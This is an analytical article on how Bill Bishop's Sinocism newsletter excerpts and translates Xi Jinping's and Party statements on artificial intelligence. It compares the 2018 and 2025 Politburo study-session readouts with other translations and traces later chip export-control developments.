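# Sinocism's excerpts of Xi Jinping and Party statements on artificial intelligence

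## How Sinocism selects and translates official Chinese texts on AI

Sinocism is an English-language newsletter on Chinese politics. Its author, Bill Bishop, selects statements by Xi Jinping and other Chinese Communist Party leaders from the Chinese official press, translates them in part or in full, and adds short comments on what they mean. He has covered artificial intelligence since at least October 2018, when Xi first gathered the Party's top leadership to study it. Most foreigners who follow Xi's views on AI cannot read them in Chinese, so their understanding depends heavily on which passages someone like Bishop chooses and how he words them in English.

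### Bishop and his readers

Bishop is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch in 1997 and lived in Beijing from 2005 to 2015. He started Sinocism there in 2011, according to *Bill Bishop*, a university profile from the 21st Century China Center. In October 2017 he became the first writer on Substack, a platform where writers sell newsletter subscriptions. *The original Substacker* (Turvill, 2021) reports that he brought 30,000 free subscribers with him. Substack described these subscribers at the time as mostly diplomats, policy makers, financial professionals, journalists and academics.

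Bishop now counts nearly 400,000 readers on Sinocism's subscription page, *Get smarter about China*. He doesn't say how many of them pay, but *Bill Bishop*, a speaker's profile from the Lowy Institute, puts the number in the thousands. Subscribers pay $20 a month or $218 a year for four issues a week, and Bishop says the newsletter has no other revenue. It also has readers in Chinese state media. In July 2021, a Xinhua magazine for journalists called Sinocism a daily must-read for Western elites who watch China. Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency.

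### Study sessions and readouts

The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior leaders at the top of the Party, holds a study session (集体学习) every month or two. An outside expert usually lectures on one subject, and then Xi, the general secretary, speaks. According to Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, a session usually has about 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary's closing remarks. The Party's Central Policy Research Office manages the topic and the content, and preparation can take months. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations who lectured in 2004, recalled four months of work and several mock seminars for a 45-minute talk.

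After that much vetting, the lecture is unlikely to surprise Xi, who chairs the meeting. Gore concluded that under Xi the sessions have drifted from learning towards policy signalling. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk similarly argued in 2025 that the sessions mostly set and publicise the leader's position, and only sometimes announce that action is coming.

After a session, state media publish an official summary, called a readout. The one for the April 2025 session on AI has eight paragraphs. The first gives the date, the subject and Xi's main line. The second says that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured and made suggestions, but not what he suggested. The other six paraphrase Xi. The readout does not mention any questions or disagreements. The Party sometimes publishes Xi's full remarks later, when they serve a purpose. Gore's example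 is a November 2015 talk on Marxist economics that appeared in August 2020. Until the full remarks are published, translators work from a paraphrase by unnamed editors.

Other official texts have a different kind of authority from readouts. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the national AI plan in a numbered notice, *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), which instructed every provincial government and ministry to carry the plan out. A readout contains no order of this kind. Its authority comes from Xi, and officials cite it to support their own policies. ChinaTalk's contributor pointed to the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain, which quoted a 2019 study session.

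Party organisations also assign readouts as required reading. The Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a monthly reading list for staff and students, includes the April AI readout among its twelve compulsory items. The first optional item is an essay on Xi's AI thinking by the computer scientist Gao Wen, which he had published in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. Ranking the essay below the readout seems about right, since well-placed people write such commentaries to explain the leader's line and the commentaries are not binding.

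Full speeches by Xi on AI are rare. The main one is his July 2026 address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which gives readers his own wording to debate. In a *Forum* on the address from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, the China analyst Rebecca Arcesati observed that his richest earlier remarks on AI had come from study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries.

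### From the day's news to a bilingual page

Bishop chooses items based on the day's news, so AI competes with everything else in Chinese politics. In Sinocism's list of issues from early November 2026, an item on Premier Li Qiang and AI came third on its day, after a falling stock market and a text by Wang Huning, another senior leader. Sinocism includes leaders' remarks on AI because leaders made them, so anyone who wants a complete record of Chinese AI policy also needs other sources.

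An issue typically opens with a summary in Bishop's own voice. In *Politburo signals more support for economy; Politburo study session on AI*, written within hours of the first AI study session, Bishop (2018) put the economy first and AI second. He gave his own interpretation of the session, telling readers that Xi wanted China to "seize the commanding heights" of the technology and joking that the Party wanted a "Red Era" of AI.

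The Sinocism issue on the April 2025 session shows how Bishop presents an official text. He first gave the state television headline in English and Chinese, named the lecturer, and remarked that He Weidong, a senior general, was missing from the video, "in another sign that he is in trouble". Then he quoted three passages of the readout and added a line or two of comment to each. He wrote that the passage on chips was bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, and put the Chinese in brackets after its key clause so that readers could check the translation. He read the passage on industry as a call to spread AI faster through the economy, and the one on foreign cooperation as a smart response to a draft American rule on exports of computing power. The full readout followed, with the Chinese original beneath each English paragraph.

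Bishop's comments in that issue are brief and tend to focus on trade, companies and rivalry with the United States. None of his three highlights came from the paragraph on AI risks, so a reader who stopped before the full text would have missed that paragraph.

Longer documents appear on separate pages hosted by Notion, a web publishing service, again with English and Chinese in alternating paragraphs. Some carry a note on the author. *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Gao's People's Daily essay, has a reminder above it that Gao's laboratory is a Huawei partner and is on the US entity list of organisations under export restrictions.

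In the 2018 issue, the opening summary is free but the rest is behind a paywall, so non-subscribers get Bishop's interpretation without the text he was interpreting. The whole April 2025 issue is free, however, as are some of his podcasts and the Notion pages.

### Claude, ChatGPT and the editor

The translation credits on Sinocism's Notion pages changed between 2025 and 2026. On Sinocism's *Global Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the English version of a plan that China published in Shanghai that July, the newsletter credits itself with the translation. A year later, the credit on Xi's Shanghai speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), reads "Translated by Claude, edited by Sinocism.com". Claude is the AI model of the American company Anthropic. A page posted in August 2026 credits OpenAI's ChatGPT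 in the same way. In that text, Li (2026) discusses translation in the age of AI and wants translators to have sound politics as well as skill in working with machines.

It is unclear how much the practice changed along with the label. The 2025 line does not name a person, and software may already have done part of the work. The 2026 lines do not show how heavily anyone edited.

In *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese*, Zhang, Beard and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The test texts were six articles from the Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, three chapters of the classical novel *A Dream of Red Mansions*, and four of Mo Yan's modern novel *Red Sorghum*. The researchers compared each machine translation with one published human translation. They used a language model to convert the two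 versions into vectors, A and B, that represent their meaning, then computed the cosine of the angle between them, A·B / (‖A‖‖B‖). A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

| Text | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Global Times articles | 0.947 (Google Translate) | 0.953 (DeepSeek) |
| *Red Sorghum* | 0.735 (Google Translate) | 0.798 (DeepSeek) |
| *A Dream of Red Mansions* | 0.699 (Google Translate) | 0.769 (DeepSeek) |

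Zhang and colleagues described translating the Global Times as basically a solved problem. Plain diplomatic sentences about China and Central Asia scored 0.98 or more on every system. Party prose is much closer to those sentences than to classical verse, because it reuses stock phrases that have stock English equivalents. The result is therefore mildly encouraging for Bishop's method. The models tested were also old, and whatever he used in July 2026 was probably better.

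But the study included no Party documents and did not test Claude. It scored translations of the news articles against the Global Times's own English versions, so a high score there means agreement with a state newspaper's translators. The researchers also acknowledge that the score misses register and idiom. A translation that swapped "safe" for "secure" would probably score almost as well, though in a text on AI that swap can matter more than the rest of the paragraph.

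For one of the questions Xi asked in his Shanghai speech, the edited Claude translation is closer to the Chinese than the government's English. The government's version reads: "How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?" The Claude version reads: "When technology challenges ethics, how is governance to keep up?" *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) worked from the government's English and proposed almost exactly the Claude wording as the more direct translation.

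Errors in fluent text are the bigger worry. *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, from political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, is his translation of an essay by a working translator. The translator gave Google Translate and ChatGPT an English sentence that began with the caveat that there was "limited evidence" for a claim. Both produced smooth Chinese that affirmed the claim, with some limits. Only someone comparing the Chinese with the English would notice, which is a good reason for Bishop to keep printing the Chinese.

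### Safe or secure

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so an English translator has to choose between them. In English-language debate about AI, "safety" usually suggests accidents and systems that escape human control, while "security" suggests attackers or national security.

In 2018 Xi told the Politburo to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) renders it. In 2025, according to Sinocism, he wanted it "safe, reliable, and controllable". The change from "secure" to "safe" almost certainly came from the translators, because DigiChina's 2018 English also matches the 2025 Chinese, 安全、可靠、可控, word for word. It therefore doesn't show that Xi's concern moved from protecting the state to the dangers of AI itself.

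Both choices make sense in context. In the 2018 sentence, the phrase comes right after a call to safeguard national security. In 2025, it follows a list of systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and the other two English versions of that readout also use "safety". The surrounding text did change between the two sessions, and that change is better evidence about Xi's thinking than the adjective.

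Translators have found no consistent rule for when to translate *anquan* as "safety" and when as "security". The opening paragraphs of Sinocism's 2025 action plan use "safe", then "secure", then "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly used "safety" in its translation of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, although the standard's own English title uses "security". CSET's translator of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* judged "security" the better word for most of the text. The Chinese government's translators sometimes use both words. The English version of Xi's 2026 speech released by the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago (2026) uses "safety and security" for a stock phrase that contains *anquan* only once.

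The choice of English word matters because foreigners draw conclusions from it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's statement that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Sheehan had argued that the Chinese term has begun to include international concerns, such as existential risk. He could be right, but the word "safety" in an English translation is not evidence that he is.

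"Controllable" (可控) has a similar problem, and the 2025 readout uses it in two senses. In the paragraph on risks, it describes AI that stays under control. In the paragraph on chips, it is part of the phrase 自主可控, which means free of dependence on foreign suppliers. CSET translates that phrase as "autonomously controllable", which a newcomer could easily think describes robots.

### Other translators of the same texts

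Readers want independent translations partly because the official English versions can be incomplete or wrong. DigiChina's editors noted in 2018 that state media often provide far less detail in English than in Chinese. In 2025, a ChinaTalk contributor found that Xinhua's English service had translated Xi's "international" public good as a "global" one, which made an offer between states sound like an offer to all of humanity.

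Bishop's main advantage used to be speed. He wrote about the 2018 session on the day it took place, and DigiChina's full translation followed five days later. By 2025 the gap had narrowed. That year's session was on a Friday, and CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is dated the following Monday. CSET can be very slow with long technical documents. Its *Translation Snapshot* lists July 2024 guidelines on AI standards that CSET translated in October 2025.

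Sinocism's free newsletter issue compares well with the institutional translations of the 2025 readout in completeness. It includes the sentence in which Xi admits to shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies, which CSET's version lacks. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the translation library of CSIS, a Washington think tank, also includes it. CSET's translator also took an idiom about doing well at technology finance literally, so in that version Xi asks officials to write financing documents. Still, CSET names its translator, explains terms in footnotes and links to an archived copy of the source, none of which Bishop did in that issue. CSIS sets the Chinese beside the English, as Bishop does, and adds a few neutral takeaways.

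DigiChina now publishes commentary by several specialists who disagree with one another, while Sinocism's commentary comes from one writer. DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session directed readers to CSET's translation, which lacks the admission of shortcomings. Ding's ChinAI comes out "(sometimes) weekly" and covers writing by Chinese researchers, journalists and companies more than statements by the leadership. All four make their translations free to read, though Ding asks readers who can afford it to pay. In his issue on machine translation, he thanked Bishop for being the first to spot a Chinese state television slide about the country's AI models.

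## The 2017 AI plan and the October 2018 Politburo session

China already had a national AI plan when Xi gathered the Politburo to study AI in October 2018. The State Council completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan) on July 8, 2017 and released it on July 20. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by four specialists on Chinese technology policy, was out by August 1. Much of what Xi told the Politburo came from the 2017 Plan, some of it almost word for word.

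### Reasons and targets

The State Council's first reason for a plan was that developed countries were treating AI as a way to become more competitive and protect their national security, and China had to take the initiative too. The second was economic growth, which had slowed to what officials call a "new normal". The third was that AI would improve public services and political control, by helping to care for an ageing population and letting officials detect changes in the public's thinking and mood early enough to keep society stable.

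The State Council ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents and claimed a world lead in voice and image recognition. But it admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

It then set targets for three dates:

| Year | China's position | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Rules |
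|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

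The core industry would have to grow by about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, and by about 20 percent a year after that. But the Plan does not define "core" or "related" industries, so officials could also get closer to a target by counting more companies.

China seems to have fallen short of the Plan's 2025 research target, which promised major breakthroughs in basic theory. In April 2025, according to Xinhua, Xi said that the country's overall strength in AI had leapt forward, but he admitted to shortcomings in areas including basic theory. Progress on rules was uneven. In September 2021 a national committee on AI governance issued ethical norms to carry out the Plan, with six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. But Xi was still calling for new AI laws in April 2025, according to CSET.

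The Plan's translators disagreed about what mattered most in it, and *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) presents their views separately. Rogier Creemers thought the Plan lacked the single clear goal of the American programme to land on the Moon and looked more like a wish list for Santa, with some phrases included only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. He also warned against reading it as a bid for world domination, since Chinese officials were mainly trying to solve problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare. Elsa Kania put more weight on international competition and the military, and thought China might overtake the United States. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw signs that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and had tied AI to almost all of its other programmes, had shaped the Plan.

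All of them had good evidence, because the Plan is long and includes material relevant to nearly every ministry. Anyone who excerpts it has to choose which of these plans to show.

### Law, ethics and safety in the Plan

The opening part of the Plan covers rivalry, growth and public services, then devotes a paragraph to risk. The State Council expected AI to change employment, violate privacy and put pressure on laws and international norms. It told officials to minimise these risks while "vigorously developing" the technology, and to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable".

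The plan's measures to support AI's development, listed near the end, include research into who bears civil and criminal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and a way to trace decisions so that someone can be held to account. The State Council wanted safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots quickly, partly so that companies could start using these machines sooner. It also called for a code of conduct for AI designers and plans for emergencies.

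In a separate passage on safety assessment, the Plan calls for regulators to hold designers accountable for their systems and to supervise how people use them, from the design of an algorithm to its results. Regulators would develop standard tests, build a shared testing platform and promote security certification. They would also examine how uncertain a system's behaviour is and whether people can interpret it. They would concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

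The State Council came closer to raising the fear of machines escaping human control when it listed "robot alienation" among the major international problems that China should study. It did not explain the term or return to it.

Triolo and Webster called the Plan's attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted", which seems fair for 2017. Its safety goals are still much vaguer than its economic ones. A ministry can check whether an industry has passed 400 billion yuan, but the Plan has no comparable measure of whether China can control AI.

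### From panopticon to competition

Bishop was away when the Plan came out. In Sinocism's *US-China Dialogue Underwhelms?* (2017), he had told readers that he would be driving to Maine that Thursday and would not publish before Monday. He then included the Plan as the sixth of eight lead items in Sinocism's *Building A Leninist Panopticon; Pressure On PRC Outbound Deals; PLA Turns 90* (2017). In the item's heading, he asked whether AI plus limited civil liberties equalled a "Leninist Panopticon". A panopticon is a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time.

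Bishop linked to the Chinese text of the Plan but translated none of it. He quoted a New York Times report that put the 2030 target for the industry at almost $150 billion. His other links were about police surveillance, software for predicting crimes and a system for ranking Party members. The Plan supports his concern, because in its section on public safety the State Council calls for video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent" police products.

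In December, in his weekly China newsletter for the news site Axios (2017), Bishop called AI the next big competition between China and the United States and thought it would most likely sharpen their rivalry. He drew on a white paper by Triolo and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who argued that the two countries already formed an AI duopoly. Neither of Bishop's items mentioned the Plan's passages on law and risk.

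### The readout of October 31, 2018

The AI session was the ninth study session of that Politburo. DigiChina noted in 2025 that Xinhua's report was still the fullest public account of it. The lecturer, Gao Wen of Peking University, sat on the committee the government had set up earlier in 2018 to advise on the Plan.

Xi began with the importance of AI, comparing it to a "lead goose" (头雁), the bird at the front of a flock, because advances in AI drive progress in other technologies and industries. In DigiChina's translation, he called faster AI development "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology. His account of where AI came from, which ranges from the mobile internet and supercomputing to brain science, closely follows the opening of the Plan.

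Xi also said that AI researchers should charge into the "no man's land" at the frontier of the field and that China should keep core technologies firmly in its own hands. Dependence on foreign suppliers was a pressing worry that year because American sanctions had nearly destroyed the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

In the second half of his remarks, Xi discussed uses of AI. He said the economy urgently needed innovations like AI as it moved from fast growth to "high-quality" growth, and he wanted AI in farming, manufacturing and services. For ordinary people, he listed uses in education, medicine, housing, transport, and care for elderly and disabled people. For "social governance", the Party's term for managing society and keeping order, he wanted smart cities, AI systems to help officials make decisions, and the "deep application" of AI in public security, which includes policing.

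Xi addressed risk near the end, in two sentences totalling about 75 words in English, just before a closing instruction to officials to study the technology. He called on officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws and ethical principles to keep AI's development healthy.

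Both sentences condense the Plan. Their three adjectives match the Plan's in Chinese, although DigiChina's translators used "safe" for *anquan* in 2017 and "secure" in 2018. The readout mentions AI's risks but omits the Plan's examples, such as job losses and privacy violations.

The short passage suggests that AI risk was a low priority for the leadership that autumn, although the Plan already contained a policy on it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) offers a likely explanation. It argues that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how the country sees its technological capabilities and its economy. In October 2018 the economy was weakening and China depended on foreign technology, so both conditions favoured growth.

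### Testing the "Red Era"

Before making his "Red Era" joke, Bishop wrote in the opening of that day's issue that the Party clearly saw AI as "the primary future technology battleground", and that the winner would gain massive economic, social and military advantages. His headline linked the session to self-reliance, the commanding heights and "winning the technology race".

The readout supports much of this. Xi did want China to occupy the high ground in core technologies and to control them itself. Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018), in *Weekly Report 2|4 10.27.2018-11.2.2018*, also noticed the competitive language and highlighted AI as a "strategic tool" for China to win in global competition. But both summaries make Xi sound slightly more triumphant than he was. The Chinese phrase is about winning the initiative (主动权) in that competition, which a country can do without winning the competition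 itself.

Other parts of Bishop's reading go beyond the text. Xi called AI strategic and important, but didn't rank it above every other technology. The readout doesn't mention the armed forces. Bishop was right that Chinese leaders expected military benefits, but the evidence is in the 2017 Plan, which has a section on sharing AI between civilian and military users.

His opening also omits most of the second half of the readout, including the parts on healthcare, policing and risk. The omission of policing is surprising because he had written of a "Leninist Panopticon" the year before, and the policing passage would have been the best support for calling the era "Red".

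The economic omission is probably more serious. Just before the AI item, Bishop covered another Politburo meeting held that day, at which the leaders admitted that the economy was getting worse. He put the problem next to one of Xi's proposed remedies, but in the opening he presented AI only as a contest with other countries. Two days later, his newsletter for Axios (2018), which was for a wider audience, reported the economic meeting but did not mention the one on AI.

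### Gao Wen restates the line

Gao's People's Daily essay on Xi's AI thinking appeared on February 24, 2025, more than six years after the 2018 session and two months before the Politburo's next session on AI. Gao opens with Xi's "lead goose" quotation from 2018 and soon repeats his line about gaining the initiative in global competition.

Gao applies them to newer technology. He discusses ChatGPT and the Chinese company DeepSeek and expects large models to remain the main route to general AI. He places China in the world's first tier overall but sees considerable challenges in theory, computing power and talent.

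The essay ends with six recommendations. The first five cover core technologies, a national computing network, open-source development, industrial uses and international cooperation, according to the full Chinese text reposted by the technology site Laoyaoba. The sixth covers safety. In it, Gao asks for a system of ethical governance to deal with data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. He also wants research on how large models work and on technical tools for supervising them, and regulation flexible enough to leave room for the technology to develop.

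Gao believes that the world is moving from "weak" AI, built for particular tasks, to "strong" AI, which will disrupt everything. He concludes that whoever makes the breakthrough first will control the direction of the future, which is an argument for going faster.

Gao had discussed the risks more fully in an academic journal article, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021), which examined the possible rights of machines, a loss of trust in society and who is responsible for an AI system's actions. The article recommended extending regulation in stages as the technology advances, and allowing enough public debate for everyone with a stake in AI safety to take part. Gao left the proposal for public debate out of his essay for the Party's newspaper.

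## The April 2025 Politburo session

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on April 25, 2025, six and a half years after the first. By then American export controls had restricted China's access to advanced chips for more than two years, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that drew worldwide attention. The anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk thought DeepSeek was the obvious reason for the session, since a few months of preparation starting in January would have ended in April.

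The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, works on computer vision, robotics and industrial automation. He has argued since at least 2016 that China should pursue basic research and practical applications together, or "grab with both hands". Xi took the same position in his remarks.

### What Xi told the Politburo

The first paragraph of the readout gives the session's subject as "strengthening the development and regulation" of AI. In it, Xi asks China to rely on itself, concentrate on applications and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and fair" direction. He wanted to do this through the "new type of nationwide system" (新型举国体制), as Sinocism translates it. CSIS has "new national system", which is even harder for a newcomer to understand. CSET's "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" is clumsy but at least suggests that the state will marshal resources. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the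 Politburo on AI*, the researcher Kristy Loke explained the idea as a balance in which the government provides organisation and resources but leaves the market to deliver the breakthroughs.

Xi credited the Party with a leap in China's AI capabilities and admitted to "shortcomings" in basic theory and core technologies. CSET's version is rosier because it lacks the admission and has Xi saying that the Party has "completed" its top-level design for AI. Sinocism and CSIS translate the Chinese verb, 完善, as "improved". It means to improve or perfect something, so "completed" is misleading.

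Xi then told officials to concentrate resources on high-end chips and basic software, and to build a system of AI hardware and software that does not depend on foreign suppliers. He also wanted AI to change how scientists do research.

On the economy, Xi listed China's advantages: plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI and a huge market. He wanted companies to take the lead in working with universities, research institutes and users to upgrade old industries and create new ones. He also called for China to coordinate the building of computing infrastructure and share more data.

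The policy tools Xi listed for supporting AI include intellectual property, taxation, government procurement and access to facilities. He also asked for AI to be taught at every level of schooling and to the general public, and for AI researchers to get better career support.

Xi then said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, ethical guidelines and standards for using AI, and to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He did not name any specific risks. The Chinese text describes the opportunities as never having existed before (前所未有) and the risks as never having been encountered before (前所未遇). All three English versions translate both expressions as "unprecedented", which is fair because the difference is small.

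Xi ended with foreign policy. He said AI could be an "international public good" and promised to help countries in the Global South (broadly, the developing world) strengthen their technological capabilities. He also wanted governments to align their strategies, rules and technical standards, and to agree soon on a global framework for governing AI.

### What the highlights left out

Bishop's three highlights covered chips, the economy and international cooperation, but not the admission of shortcomings, the policy measures or the risks.

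Half of the session's stated subject was regulation, but Sinocism's highlights include nothing about regulating AI inside China. The television headline it quoted only hints at regulation, with the word "orderly". The highlights cover China's plans to make its own chips, use AI across the economy and court the countries that Washington was restricting. These plans are all in the readout, but someone who read only the highlights would conclude that Xi had gathered the Politburo to work out how to withstand American pressure.

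The risk paragraph was the most serious omission because it contained some of the newest language in the readout. In DigiChina's forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted that China's leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date.

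Lack of space does not explain the omission, since CSET's introduction to its translation includes both the risks and the call for new laws in only a few sentences. CSIS listed the warning and response systems among its three takeaways. Bishop was probably thinking of what his readers, many of whom follow companies and trade, needed that day. Anyone who scrolled to the full translation could correct the impression.

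### Nvidia and Huawei

Bishop predicted bad news for Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, and good news for Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, but Xi named neither company in the readout. Xi asked for better Chinese chips but did not tell anyone to stop buying American ones, so Bishop was inferring that policy from Xi's request.

He eventually turned out to be right. The market researcher IDC counted about four million AI cards shipped in China in 2025, 55 percent from Nvidia and 41 percent from Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Nvidia's share fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28 percent, according to IDC figures in Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

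American export controls caused much of Nvidia's decline, so these figures alone can't show that Xi's policy mattered. The history of Nvidia's H200 chip is better evidence. After a summit with Xi in 2025, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the United States began reviewing export applications individually. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip to reduce its dependence on American technology.

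By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that it had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

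Huawei did well, as Bishop expected, but so did other Chinese chipmakers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. In the autumn, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that its Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. IDC still ranked Nvidia ahead for the first half of the year.

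Sales figures also don't show how the chips are used. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Nvidia still dominated the most demanding work, training the most advanced models. Within weeks of the session, the US Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

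### The AI Diffusion rule

Bishop linked the paragraph on international cooperation to the American AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and required licences for exports of advanced chips and of the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced AI models. It was an interim final rule, already in effect, and companies had to start complying on May 15, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Bishop mistakenly called it a draft.

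That date was only 20 days after the Politburo session, so the timing fits Bishop's reading. Xi was offering to help other countries with their technology when many governments were about to learn how many American chips they could buy. Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 Plan, also connected the readout to the rule, but he pointed to a different paragraph, in which Xi demanded Chinese chips and software. Triolo saw this demand as a direct response to American policies, including the rule, that could leave China behind.

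Other motives could explain the paragraph on cooperation just as well. Helen Toner of CSET linked it to America's retreat from international leadership under Trump. ChinaTalk's contributor thought Xi wanted compatible rules abroad so that Chinese AI could spread without a backlash, and summarized Xi's offer to other countries as "work with China on AI, you'll get a good deal."

The rule seems to have been at most one reason for the offer. Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, 15 months before the rule existed. On May 13, 18 days after the session, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but China still published a global action plan that July and founded an international AI organisation a year later.

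The rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half, until the United States formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026. The same document introduced new limits on other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide, lists new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American companies are exempt, but the requirements remain for others, so governments there still have reason to consider a Chinese offer.

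### The "point of no return"

Bishop's boldest inference was that the United States and China had reached "the point of no return in building bifurcated AI systems", no matter how far Washington might roll back its export controls.

The readout was weak evidence of the split, because Xi had already told the Politburo in 2018 that China must keep core AI technologies in its own hands, and Nvidia remained the market leader in China for years afterwards. Bishop, though, called the session only "more evidence" of the split.

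But the second half of his sentence was a real prediction, and it was tested when Washington loosened its controls on the H200. Beijing responded by keeping most of the chips out. Few people would have expected that from a country short of computing power, so it is strong evidence that he was right.

The separation is far from complete. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026, according to AsiaOne. Chinese companies can also use American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this by requiring a licence for chips that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The Commerce Department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes the rule as a way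 to keep companies from getting around existing controls.

Models also cross borders more easily than chips. ChinaTalk's contributor noted that programmers in Indonesia can download DeepSeek's R1 model and build on it. Bishop's claim is therefore much better supported for hardware than for AI as a whole. It is impossible to know after 19 months whether the split is permanent, and Chinese companies' growing demand for computing power gives Beijing a reason to let in more foreign chips.

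### Comparing 2018 with 2025

The full text of the 2025 readout is most informative when compared with the 2018 readout. The table uses Sinocism's English version for 2025 and DigiChina's, from *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), for 2018.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated subject | The current status and trends of AI development | Strengthening the development and regulation of AI |
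| Risk passage | Two sentences within the last paragraph, about 75 words | A separate paragraph, second to last, about 63 words |
| Public security uses | "Deep application" of AI in public security | None |
| International cooperation | None | The whole last paragraph |

Regulation became part of the session's official subject. The Party prepares these meetings carefully, so the change is hard to dismiss as a matter of style. Sinocism translates 监管 as "regulation", while the CSET and CSIS versions use "supervision". The Chinese word covers both.

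Wagner and Zhou found it unusual for such a high-level document to spend an entire paragraph on safety. In English, that paragraph is slightly shorter than the two sentences on risk in the 2018 readout. But the whole 2025 readout is a little over half as long as the earlier one, so the share devoted to risk rose from about 6 percent to nearly 10 percent. These figures are approximate because different people translated the two texts. The content changed more than the length did. The 2018 readout described the risks as "potential", while the 2025 readout treated them as present, and Xi now asked for systems to detect and respond to them.

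In 2018 Xi discussed other countries only in terms of competition. In 2025 he added a paragraph on cooperation, but he still wanted China to "seize the initiative" in AI.

### How much the risk language meant

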